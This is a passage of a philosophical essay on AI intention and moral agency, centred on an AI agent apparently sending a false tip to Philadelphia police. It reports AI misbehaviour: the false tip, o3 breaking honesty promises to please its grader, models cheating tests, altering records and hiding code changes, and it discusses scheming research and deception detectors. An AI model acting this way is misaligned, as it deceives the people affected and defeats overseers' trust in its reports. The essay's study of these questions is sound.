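To say what the model intended, we need to know what an intention is and how it differs from a desire. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman answers by describing the work that intentions do. People have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own future selves, so they settle some questions in advance. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take the train to a wedding on Saturday. Her intention then does three things:

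1. It gives her problems to solve, such as when to leave and where to buy a ticket.
2. It rules out options that don't fit with it, such as minding a neighbour's dog on Saturday.
3. It resists reconsideration. She doesn't reopen the question every morning, although a rail strike would be a good reason to.

A desire does none of this by itself. She can want both to go to the wedding and to mind the dog, but she can't rationally intend both if she believes she can't do both. For Bratman, intentions are typically parts of larger plans. Those plans are usually partial, and the woman fills in the details as Saturday approaches.

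Bratman uses these roles to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. In his example of two bomber pilots, the Terror Bomber wants to kill the children in a school to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The Strategic Bomber wants to destroy the munitions factory next door and knows that the explosion will also kill the children. Suppose each considers moving some troops, which would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. The Terror Bomber has to reject the idea because it would spoil his plan, but the Strategic Bomber doesn't, because the deaths are not part of his plan. Similarly, only the Terror Bomber has to work out how to make sure that the children die.

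The same comparison gives a test for the Philadelphia tip. If the page had carried a notice that nobody reads anonymous tips, a system trying to mislead detectives would have needed another way to get its tip read, while a system producing example content would have had no reason to do anything differently.

Bratman also denies that someone who does a thing intentionally must have intended to do it. He imagines a man playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The man knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both. If he hits the first target, he hits it intentionally, since he was aiming at it and has the skill. But he can't rationally have intended to hit both, and he had no more intention to hit the first than the second, so he didn't intend to hit the first. In the same way, the model might have submitted the tip intentionally while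 having only a more general intention, such as carrying out some task on each page.

### What could settle things in a language model agent

Bratman defines intentions by what they do, so he doesn't require them to be made of anything in particular. In 1988 he and two AI researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned his theory into a design for an artificial agent. A filter discards options that are incompatible with the agent's existing plans, so the agent doesn't have to weigh them. An override lets through any option important enough to justify reconsidering a plan.

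Language model agents have something similar when they write plans down. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model to control 25 characters in a simulated town. Each character drafted a plan for the day, stored it in memory and broke it into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. When a character noticed something new, the model decided whether the character should continue with the plan or react. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Of the twelve characters invited, five came. Three others said they had conflicting commitments, and the remaining four said they were interested but had not planned to go, which resembles having a desire without an intention.

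A written plan settles what an agent will do only if it affects what happens next. One can test this by changing the plan and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes too. The text-grid experiment suggests that written reasoning can influence a choice without settling it.

Memory matters because intentions, on Bratman's account, persist over time. An agent with stored notes can resume a project the next day, and the notes can rule out options it would otherwise have considered. But the software around the model often determines when the model receives the notes. So if the notes count as part of an intention, the intention belongs to the whole agent and not to the model alone.

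The third candidate is the model's internal activity. The Anthropic study that examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers also examined how it writes rhyming verse. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's activity represented the word "rabbit" before the model began the second line. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The early choice of a last word shaped the words that led up to it, much as the wedding shapes the woman's week. This plan covers only one line, though.

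In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's instruction to invent and perform example tasks was a partial plan in Bratman's sense. The model had to fill in the details, and it chose to make a tip the task for this page. The ban on personal data also seems to have worked like Bratman's filter, because the model completed the message but left the name blank. The simplest intention that would explain this is to submit a plausible tip as the example task, which includes nothing about what the police would come to believe.

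### What went wrong with talking apes

Some researchers think it is too early to attribute even modest intentions to AI systems on this kind of evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not want it to have, with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language.

In the best-known anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have signed about the water and then about the bird. Herbert Terrace ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, hoping to show that an ape could form sentences. He studied film of the sessions, found that Nim often repeated signs his teachers had just made, and concluded that Nim could not form sentences.

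Summerfield and colleagues find the same three faults in much of the research on scheming. Researchers are too ready to see human traits in the system, rely too heavily on anecdotes and descriptions of striking behaviour, and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to state hypotheses and test them against proper controls, but they don't conclude that AI systems can't scheme.

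The Philadelphia tip is the kind of case they warn about, a single episode in which a model wrote something that would be sinister if a person had written it. It is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model submitted forms on other pages, and whether it did so less often when a human would read them. The request to perform example tasks may also have prompted the behaviour, as Nim's teachers prompted his signs.

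Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda raise a related problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (November 2025). To check whether a detector works, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are not yet available. To call a false statement strategic deception, researchers have to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and both are hard to establish.

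Beliefs are hard to establish partly because a model's assertions can depend on the role it is playing. The same model may describe a drug's side effects accurately when a patient asks, and deny them when a user asks it to play a dishonest salesman. It would be odd to conclude that its belief had changed. With a human actor, we can set aside what he says on stage and look at how he behaves at home, but it isn't obvious which of a language model's conversations take place outside a role. The model that wrote the tip might have been deceiving the police or writing lines for an imaginary witness.

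As with the chess computer, more than one goal fits the behaviour. The tip could have come from a goal of finishing the task, pleasing whoever assesses the result, or continuing the text in the most typical way.

### Replies to the sceptics

Researchers who study individual cases of misbehaviour can answer that they don't mean these cases to prove anything general. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes the purpose of such case studies as finding "concrete anchor points" for otherwise abstract threats. Once someone has seen an agent alter records or hide a code change, others can measure how often agents do similar things and build safeguards.

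This is a good reason to collect anecdotes whatever one thinks about the model's mind. But the same post defines agentic misalignment as a model pursuing "its own motivation" against a user's instructions, and altered records aren't enough to establish that the model had such a motivation. A developer who wants to prevent altered records may not need to establish it, since a safeguard that stops a false tip works equally well whether the model was lying or filling in a sample form. The motivation matters more for predicting what the model will do in untested situations.

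In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend the attributions more directly. They argue that agents like the characters in Park's town have beliefs, desires and plans because they store these as sentences, which play roughly the same roles that beliefs, desires and plans play in people. For example, an agent that stores the sentence "There is a party at five" uses it to decide where to go. Searle would reply that the sentences mean something only to the people who read them. But anyone who accepts Bratman's approach already identifies intentions by their role.

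This argument works best for agents that keep their plans in a form people can read and edit. It gives less support to claims about unwritten goals, which are the focus of research on scheming. To establish that a model has such a goal, researchers have to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes in the way that goal would produce.

### One model with two opposite beliefs

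Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this for one goal in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

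To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking their explicit promise to be honest.

They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table gives the percentage of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

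| What the documents said | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | 24% | 9% |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have broken more promises in the second row than in the first. Both versions broke fewer, and the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on. The later version had already broken the promise about 87 per cent of the time before reading any of the documents, so they didn't make it more dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. The earlier version broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew its attention to honesty.

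Højmark and colleagues also tried preferences with no moral significance, such as whether the grader or the users liked double quotation marks in code. They measured each shift as a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are how often the two copies do what one of the two parties prefers. For comparison, the promise results come to about 0.7 for the earlier version of o3 and 4.2 for the later one. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader tended to rise during training. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that later versions were just more easily swayed by documents of any kind, so it is the sort of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

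In another test, the researchers compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests to get reward. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version by 86.

They changed the models' beliefs through training because stating the grader's preference in the prompt didn't work reliably. A model may disbelieve the statement or suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so its apparent loyalty to users was an attempt to please a grader. Written reasoning is not a sufficient guide either. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

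The design resembles Adams and Dickinson's experiment, in which rats learned away from the lever that the food it delivered was no longer worth having. Similarly, the model learned outside the task what the grader rewards, and then behaved differently in the task. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have made both copies break them at the same rate. Both sets of documents also mentioned honesty, task completion, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, so the difference must depend on who preferred what. The results are therefore good evidence of something that works like a belief combined with something that works like a desire.

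If the model consistently acts like an AI that cares about graders across coding tasks, it isn't clear what more it needs to have that goal in those tasks, even if a sceptic could still say it is playing a part. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking only as a property of a model in a given range of situations, and allow that the same model might behave differently in ordinary conversation. They also don't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

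Percentages over hundreds of attempts also let us draw conclusions about single attempts. Under the first set of documents, the later version broke the promise in about 87 out of every 100 attempts. In at most about 9 of those, it would also have broken the promise under the second set. So at least 78 of the 87 broken promises, or 90 per cent, would not have happened if the model had held the opposite beliefs. For the earlier version, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 16 out of 40. Any particular broken promise by the later version therefore very probably depended on what the model believed about the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether the model had also settled on breaking the promise in advance, as we would expect on Bratman's account of intention.

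This does not show that Claude Haiku 4.5 was seeking reward in Philadelphia, since it is a different model with different training. But researchers could adapt the method to the tip. They could teach one copy of the model that detectives read every tip and another that the form is a dummy nobody reads, then run both several hundred times on a copy of the police page on a closed network. If the first copy submitted more false tips, that would be evidence that it aimed to mislead. If it submitted fewer, it would seem to take the readers into account and try to avoid deceiving them. Equal rates would support Anthropic's view that the model was only producing example content, but they would also fit a model that knew detectives would read the tip and was as indifferent to this as Knobe's chairman was to the environment. To tell these two explanations apart, the researchers would need to find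 out whether the model had registered, before it submitted the form, that somebody would read it.

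## A proposal for moral agents without minds

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the Philadelphia police false information, whether or not it meant to. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a system can be a moral agent even if it never intends anything. On their view, a moral agent is a source of good or evil, and it doesn't need free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality".

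Floridi and Sanders's main example takes place in a hospital, where two agents, H and W, look after patients. Both record how a patient is doing, decide for themselves how to adjust conditions such as room temperature, and revise their procedures when treatments succeed or fail. H kills a patient, and W cures one. One agent is a human and the other is a machine, but the reader can't tell from the description which is which. They conclude that anyone who counts the human as a moral agent should count the machine as one too.

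An obvious objection is that the description leaves out whatever makes the human a moral agent, so Floridi and Sanders have to explain why it contains the right amount of detail.

### Levels of abstraction

A *level of abstraction* is a set of observables, the features of a system that an observer has chosen to record. For example, three people might discuss the same car. A buyer notes that it has had one owner and has an anti-theft device, a mechanic notes that somebody has replaced the engine, and an economist notes that spare parts are expensive. All three are right, but each has a different model of the car.

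Floridi and Sanders think that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which we describe it. At a very abstract level, anything that produces an effect is an agent, including an earthquake. They exclude earthquakes by adding three criteria:

- **Interactivity.** The system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy.** The system can change its state without responding directly to something outside it.
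- **Adaptability.** Its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so it can learn from experience.

They illustrate the criteria with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, containing coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played, but doubles them after a draw and quadruples them after a win. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

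Someone who watches a single game can't see Menace learn, so at that level it isn't adaptable. Over a long series of games an observer can see its play improve, and at that level it is an agent. But someone who can look inside the boxes sees that Menace always follows the same rule, drawing a bead at random from whatever the box contains. At this most detailed level, it isn't adaptable and so isn't an agent.

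Floridi and Sanders think the middle level is usually the right one for modern software, because users can't read the code. This is hard to accept as a basis for moral status, because the same spam filter would be a moral agent for the customer who bought it but not for the engineer who wrote it. They deny that the choice of level is arbitrary, since we can compare levels and choose the one that best suits our purpose. But they would need to show that the customer's level suits *moral* purposes better than the engineer's, and the fact that the customer knows less doesn't show this. They do have a fair point against anyone who thinks the engineer's view settles whether the filter is an agent, since by that standard Nozick's Martians could deny that humans are agents.

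### Good and evil as a threshold

For Floridi and Sanders, an action is morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such an action. They then define a good agent by a threshold. If x stands for the values of the observables, f for a function of those values, and t for a tolerance, then the agent is morally good as long as

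f(x) ≤ t

at all times, and evil if it ever exceeds t. For a spam filter, f could be the proportion of messages it puts in the wrong place. If t is 1 per cent, a filter that misplaces 8 messages in 1,000 is good and one that misplaces 12 is evil. For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, f could be the distance between how well they are and how well they should be.

People choose the tolerance, using their own ethical judgement. The filter can meet or miss this standard, but it doesn't help set it and can't recognise it as a standard. "Evil" here means something close to "unacceptably unreliable". That is useful to know about a filter, but people mean much more when they call a murderer evil.

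### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to scold a piece of software. They therefore separate accountability from responsibility, which philosophers often treat as the same. An agent is *accountable* for anything it brings about that can be judged morally good or bad. To be *responsible*, it must also have the right intentional states. Only responsible agents deserve praise or blame.

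They give three examples of moral agents that aren't responsible. Parents correct small children before the children are old enough to blame. A search-and-rescue dog saves lives, though for the dog it is a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite his efforts to avoid both.

These examples support the distinction but not mindless morality, because children, dogs and Oedipus all have minds. Oedipus meant to kill the man he met on the road, but he didn't know the man was his father. In Davidson's terms, he intentionally killed a man but did not intentionally kill his father. His ignorance excuses him, but the same excuse cannot apply to a spam filter, because a spam filter does nothing intentionally.

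Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, rejects the distinction between accountability and responsibility. She argues that morality is about evaluation, so identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating her as responsible for what she does. The dispute is partly verbal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness and causation. Véliz uses "accountable" to mean that an agent must answer to others for her conduct, while Floridi and Sanders mean only that the agent was the source of the harm.

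On Floridi and Sanders's view, people can respond to a harmful machine by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it, or deleting it, much as antivirus programs repair, quarantine or delete infected files. They compare this to raising a river's banks after a flood, which nobody regards as punishing the river. They also think their view frees us from always having to find a human culprit, which can be hard when large teams write software, often from parts whose origin they don't know, and the programs may then change themselves.

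*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (Grodzinsky et al., 2008) argues against this conclusion, using the same levels of abstraction to bring out the differences between computers and human moral agents. The designer is not visible at the user's level, but at the designer's level her intentions still limit what the machine does, even if it modifies its own program. When deciding who should answer for a harm, there is a good case for choosing a level at which the designer is visible.

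### Whose intentions and whose goals?

The American philosopher Deborah Johnson had made a related objection in 2006. One can set it out as follows:

1. A moral agent's behaviour must come from its own intention to act, and such intentions arise from the agent's freedom.
2. A computer's intentionality comes from the people who design and use it.
3. So computers are not moral agents.

According to a paper published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Johnson also requires a moral agent's act to help or harm somebody. Computers can do this, so Johnson calls them moral *entities* to distinguish them from rocks and trees, which nobody made for a purpose. She thinks that when someone acts with a computer, we should evaluate the designer, the machine and the user together. Brey (2014) similarly proposes calling artefacts "moral factors" when they have moral implications.

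Floridi and Sanders reply that we can't observe intentional states directly, in machines or in people, so we should first ask who caused the good or evil. This seems hasty, since courts can't observe intentions directly but routinely infer them from evidence. A better reply questions the second premise, which depends on the disputed idea that machines can have only derived intentionality.

Johnson's conclusion is also closer to theirs than it looks. All three think that computers matter morally but don't deserve blame. They disagree mainly about whether to call such things "moral agents".

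Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, makes the argument about goals instead of intentions. She imagines a program that monitors a user's mental health. When the evidence is unclear, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and urges the user to get help. Nobody wrote a rule for this user, so the program derived its response itself. But overestimating the risk makes sense only given the designers' aim of encouraging people to seek help. Popa argues that any goals such a system sets for itself are sub-goals that serve the goals people gave it. She accepts that it may have minimal agency but denies that it can be morally responsible. She traces responsibility to the designers, and perhaps to the doctors who thought the program suitable for this patient.

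Her argument depends on the premises that machines pursue only goals that people gave them, or sub-goals of those goals, and that nobody is responsible for pursuing a goal that somebody else supplied.

Neither premise is secure. During reinforcement learning without safety training, OpenAI's o3 moved towards doing whatever it believed its grader rewarded. Its developers supplied the rewards, but they didn't want a model that cares about graders. The other premise fails to account for a hired killer, who gets his goal from a client and is still a murderer. He is responsible because he could have assessed the job and turned it down. So whether a system can reject a goal for a good reason seems more important than where the goal came from.

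Popa's practical conclusion can hold without either premise. In one of her examples, a toy robot learns to run around the flat and injures a child. Its makers should have tested for this whether or not the robot's goals are in some sense its own.

### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

The critics discussed so far ask where a machine's aims come from. Others think that even a machine with its own aims would lack something if it had no experiences. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, an outline of an argument that he published in full in 2009, reasons roughly like this:

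1. A moral agent is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards.
2. Accountability requires the capacity to choose freely and the knowledge of right and wrong.
3. Both of these presuppose consciousness, and praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame.
4. So only conscious beings can be moral agents.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Himma breaks knowledge of right and wrong into four abilities: using moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly to clear cases. Current language models can do all of this in conversation. They can explain, for example, why setting fire to someone violates the rule against murder. If these abilities require consciousness, Himma has to show that the models don't really have them, and their performance makes that harder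 than it was in 2009.

The point about pride and shame is stronger, but it concerns only whether a machine is a fit target of punishment. Punishing something that can't suffer may well be pointless, but that wouldn't show that it can't do wrong or act for a moral reason.

Véliz addresses this gap. A *zombie*, in philosophy, is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but with no experiences. A *moral* zombie would give to charity, keep promises and insult people just as we do, without ever feeling guilt or pity. Véliz thinks that algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform, and that neither can be moral agents. Suppose someone asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and it moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason she gave, since it has no idea what hurting is like. In outline:

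1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, such as the fact that something hurts.
2. To appreciate such a reason, one must have felt pleasure or pain.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms are not moral agents.

The second premise comes from David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Véliz admits that she can't prove the third, but she sees no more evidence of feeling in algorithms than in rocks. For a system that feels nothing, she says, "values" can only be items on a list with numbers attached.

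The second premise doesn't require someone to have felt the particular pain in question, since Véliz accepts that a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. People born unable to feel physical pain can still know that it is wrong to stand on someone's foot, but they have presumably suffered in other ways, so they are not a counterexample. The deciding case would be a being that has never felt anything, and we have no uncontroversial example of one that seems to understand harm.

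Some of Véliz's other evidence is out of date. In 2021 she could write that nobody can *persuade* an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. People now change language models' behaviour by arguing with them in ordinary language, and the models refuse some tasks on moral grounds. Developers trained them to refuse, so the refusals don't prove that the models appreciate the reasons they give. But the simple contrast between programming and persuasion no longer holds.

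Véliz also warns that machines will need stand-ins for moral reasons. A robot programmed never to make people cry, for example, would stop a doctor from vaccinating children. This is a danger in actual systems but not an objection to moral zombies, which by definition handle every case as well as a person would. Her most practical worry is that blaming machines will let the people behind them escape blame. That is a reason to be careful about calling machines moral agents, but it isn't evidence that they are not. Blaming a machine also need not excuse the people behind it, since two people can both be fully to blame for the same burglary.

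### Responding to moral reasons

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies to these arguments while accepting the critics' high standard. She regards Floridi and Sanders's account as a revision of what "moral agent" means, and works with a stricter account on which a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. The stricter account requires four capacities: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that a being without experiences could have each of them, so even this account doesn't make consciousness necessary for moral agency.

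She uses "consciousness" to mean experience, such as what it is like to be in pain. She contrasts this with *access* consciousness. A state is access conscious if a system can use the state's contents in memory and reasoning. She agrees that moral agents need access consciousness, which even a zombie would have.

Her argument about action starts from the standard theory that beliefs, desires and intentions cause an agent's actions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without feeling anything in particular. A teacher can want a marker to write on the board without feeling anything in particular either. The leading theories define belief by what it represents, by patterns of behaviour, or by its causes and effects, and none of these definitions refers to experience.

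The weakness in Semler's argument is that her examples involve people. They show that a conscious being can have a belief it isn't experiencing, but she wants to conclude that a being with no experiences at all could have beliefs. Searle held that an unconscious state counts as mental only because it could in principle become conscious, which would rule out beliefs in a being that can't be conscious. Semler can answer that the leading theories of belief don't require this, so anyone who does must argue for it. That answer is reasonable, but it makes her conclusion depend on those theories.

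Semler says that an agent must be able to use moral concepts accurately and perhaps also recombine them freely. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. She doesn't claim that existing AI systems meet the standard.

If Semler is right, what matters is whether a system responds to moral reasons, and researchers can investigate that. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, whom Véliz also cites, holds that a person deserves praise for an action only if she acts for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because a camera is recording him does the right thing but deserves no moral credit. One could test whether the camera is his reason by switching it off and checking whether he still gives correct change.

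The experiment that gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about its grader worked similarly. Both copies had made the same promise to be honest, but the later version usually kept it only if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A model that treated the promise as a strong moral reason should usually have kept it either way. This is good evidence that the model wasn't responding much to the moral reason in this task, and it holds whether or not the model was conscious. However, the model had received no safety training, so we can't infer much from the result about models that have.

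### What psychopaths lack

Psychopaths are the closest human test case. They are often intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but they show little guilt or sympathy. Véliz uses them to argue that intelligence doesn't produce moral agency. She follows Neil Levy, who thinks psychopaths are not full moral agents because they don't respond to moral reasons *as* moral reasons.

But psychopaths can feel pain and pleasure, so they also show that sentience isn't enough for moral agency. Véliz accepts this, since she claims only that sentience is necessary. She adds that psychopaths may feel less than other people, because people who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. The correlation is some evidence for this, but a person who feels less pain still knows what pain is.

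Philosophers on the other side say that if anything disqualifies psychopaths, it is their failure to respond to reasons. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that their lack of empathy can't be the explanation. She pointed to autistic people who find it hard to read others' feelings but are highly conscientious and work out what they owe to others by reasoning. This is some evidence against the view that morality depends on empathy, but it is limited because people who have difficulty reading feelings may still care about them. And since autistic people are as sentient as anyone else, the comparison can't show that a being without feelings could be moral.

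It isn't even clear that psychopaths fail to recognise moral reasons. One test is whether someone can tell acts that are wrong in themselves, such as hitting a person, from acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them. A small 1995 study by James Blair found that psychopaths did not make the distinction. But when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave a modified version of the test to 109 prisoners in 2012, overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did. So psychopaths may know the difference and not care. Courts generally treat them as responsible, and if the courts are right, moral emotions are less important than Véliz thinks.

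Studying psychopaths can't settle whether machines could be moral agents, because psychopaths have feelings but respond poorly to moral reasons. We would need the opposite case, a being that responds well to moral reasons but feels nothing. A machine might be the first such being, but we could use it as evidence only if we already agreed that it was responding to reasons and not just imitating people who do.

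### Agency without intelligence

In 2004 Floridi and Sanders set aside the question of whether machines have minds. Floridi (2023) answers it in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, arguing that language models process text with extraordinary success but have no intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability. The abstract of Floridi's lecture *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* (Moritz College of Law) describes AI as a "decoupling" of successful agency from intelligence. On this view, AI systems act effectively and solve problems without understanding, intention or real reasoning.

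If minimal agency is enough for action, a bacterium can act without intelligence. On Floridi's account, the new development is that machines succeed at tasks for which people need intelligence. In the terms of the 2004 paper, such machines could be accountable but never responsible, because responsibility requires intentional states.

Part of Floridi's case rests on mistakes that language models made in 2023. One model couldn't name the only daughter of Laura's mother, and models sometimes failed at elementary logic and simple mathematics. Such failures are now much rarer, so they no longer support the thesis well. Floridi could reply that success doesn't show intelligence either, because his thesis is that a system can succeed at tasks without it. But then it is hard to see why the mistakes were evidence for the thesis. The thesis needs an account of what understanding is and why language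 models can't have it.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, offers perhaps the strongest recent argument against moral agency in language models, because it doesn't depend on any limit to what they can do. It draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a practice in which people keep score of one another's commitments. Someone who makes a promise takes on a commitment, and others can challenge her, ask for her reasons, and stop trusting her if she breaks it. She has to live with those consequences. Fenoglio argues that when a language model produces "I promise", only the people involved can bear any consequences. Being committed is a position in a practice, so no behaviour could show that a model occupies it, however capable the model becomes.

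The argument explains why it feels empty to hold a chatbot to its word. But Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position, and this raises a problem. If standing comes entirely from human practice, people could make a machine responsible by treating it as responsible. Medieval courts in France tried and executed pigs for killing children, but the trials did not make the pigs responsible. The courts were wrong about what pigs can understand. So the capacities that Fenoglio treats as secondary still matter, because they determine whether it makes sense to hold something responsible.

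The best case for moral agency in language models depends on Semler's argument and on evidence that nobody has yet produced. If consciousness isn't required, and if a model were found to keep its promises because it had made them, even in unfamiliar situations and regardless of what it believed about graders, then Véliz's objection would have to rest only on the model's lack of feeling.

### Three meanings of "moral agent"

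Much of the disagreement arises because people use "moral agent" to mean something that causes good or harm, something that follows moral reasons, or something that can appropriately be blamed. The table applies each meaning to the model that sent the false police tip.

| Meaning | What it requires | Was Claude Haiku 4.5 one? |
|---|---|---|
| Source of good and harm | Interactivity, autonomy, adaptability, and actions that can cause good or evil | Yes, at a suitable level of abstraction |
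| Follower of moral reasons | Acting, at least sometimes, because of what makes an act right or wrong | Unknown |
| Fit target of blame | Responding to moral reasons, with enough control and choice, and perhaps being able to feel shame | Probably not |

The "yes" needs the same qualification as for Menace. The model looks adaptable to someone watching it work, because its responses change with what it has read, but someone who could inspect it would see a fixed program applied to a growing text.

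Each meaning matters for a different decision. If the model was a source of harm, its developers have a reason to monitor it, retrain it or take it offline, and they don't need a theory of its mind to do so. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the term "agentic tool" for systems that pursue goals with some autonomy but aren't presumed to be morally responsible. This term would cover this case with less risk of confusion.

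Anyone deciding how far to trust the model has reason to care whether it follows moral reasons. A model that avoids lying because lying wrongs people will probably also avoid it on an unfamiliar website that no instruction mentions. A model that has only learned a list of forbidden actions may not, because the list can have gaps. In the Philadelphia case, for example, Anthropic's instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

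Anthropic can truthfully say that the false tip came from its model and that nobody told the model to contact the police. These facts make the model accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense, but they don't excuse the people who decided to let it carry out made-up tasks on real websites.

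## An autonomous weapon and whether a machine can be answerable

A pilotless aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI system controlling it has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing will frighten other troops. It has not mistaken the soldiers for anyone else or misread its orders. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should face trial when there is no pilot.

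Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, thinks that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. The enemy's lives matter enough that someone should take responsibility for ending them, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that some deaths in any war will be nobody's fault, but concludes that armies must not use a type of weapon that regularly causes deaths for which nobody is responsible.

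### Programmer, commander, machine

The programmers are to blame if they were careless, but they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army took on that risk. Sparrow's main point is that a system that learns from experience can make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

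Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow objects that an officer decides where to aim a gun, but this aircraft chose its own target. The more the choice was the aircraft's, the less fair it is to punish the officer for it.

That leaves the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders don't control but are too young to take the blame for them.

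Armies could require a human to approve every attack. Sparrow expects armies to abandon this rule, because air combat will become too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the radio link. The rule also wouldn't remove the problem if the human relied on a computer to tell friend from foe.

All of this treats the bombing as something the aircraft did. Sparrow's later paper *Robots and respect* discusses a related objection, that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, and finds that the strongest form of this objection works only if the robot itself does the killing. If an officer kills using the robot, the objection depends on conventions about what respect requires. *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, which is about weapons that can't reliably recognise surrender, similarly connects responsibility for casualties to whether such a system is more like a weapon or more like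 the platform that carries one.

### Machines that go on learning

Sparrow's point about programmers resembles Matthias's argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias holds that a person is responsible for what she does only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives in light of them. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes this control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nothing in the accepted way of using candles prepared her for that.

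With a learning machine, Matthias argues, the operator and the programmer may both lack the control needed to be held responsible. He imagines a Mars rover that records what different kinds of ground look like and how hard they were to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the error came from data the rover gathered on Mars. Matthias calls such a case a responsibility gap.

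Matthias traces the gap to changes in how people make software. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the program and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers, so its makers have to test it to infer what it has learned. If the network keeps learning in use, their tests go out of date, and some mistakes are unavoidable because it learns by trial and error. He doesn't think society will give up such machines, since simpler ones can't do the same work.

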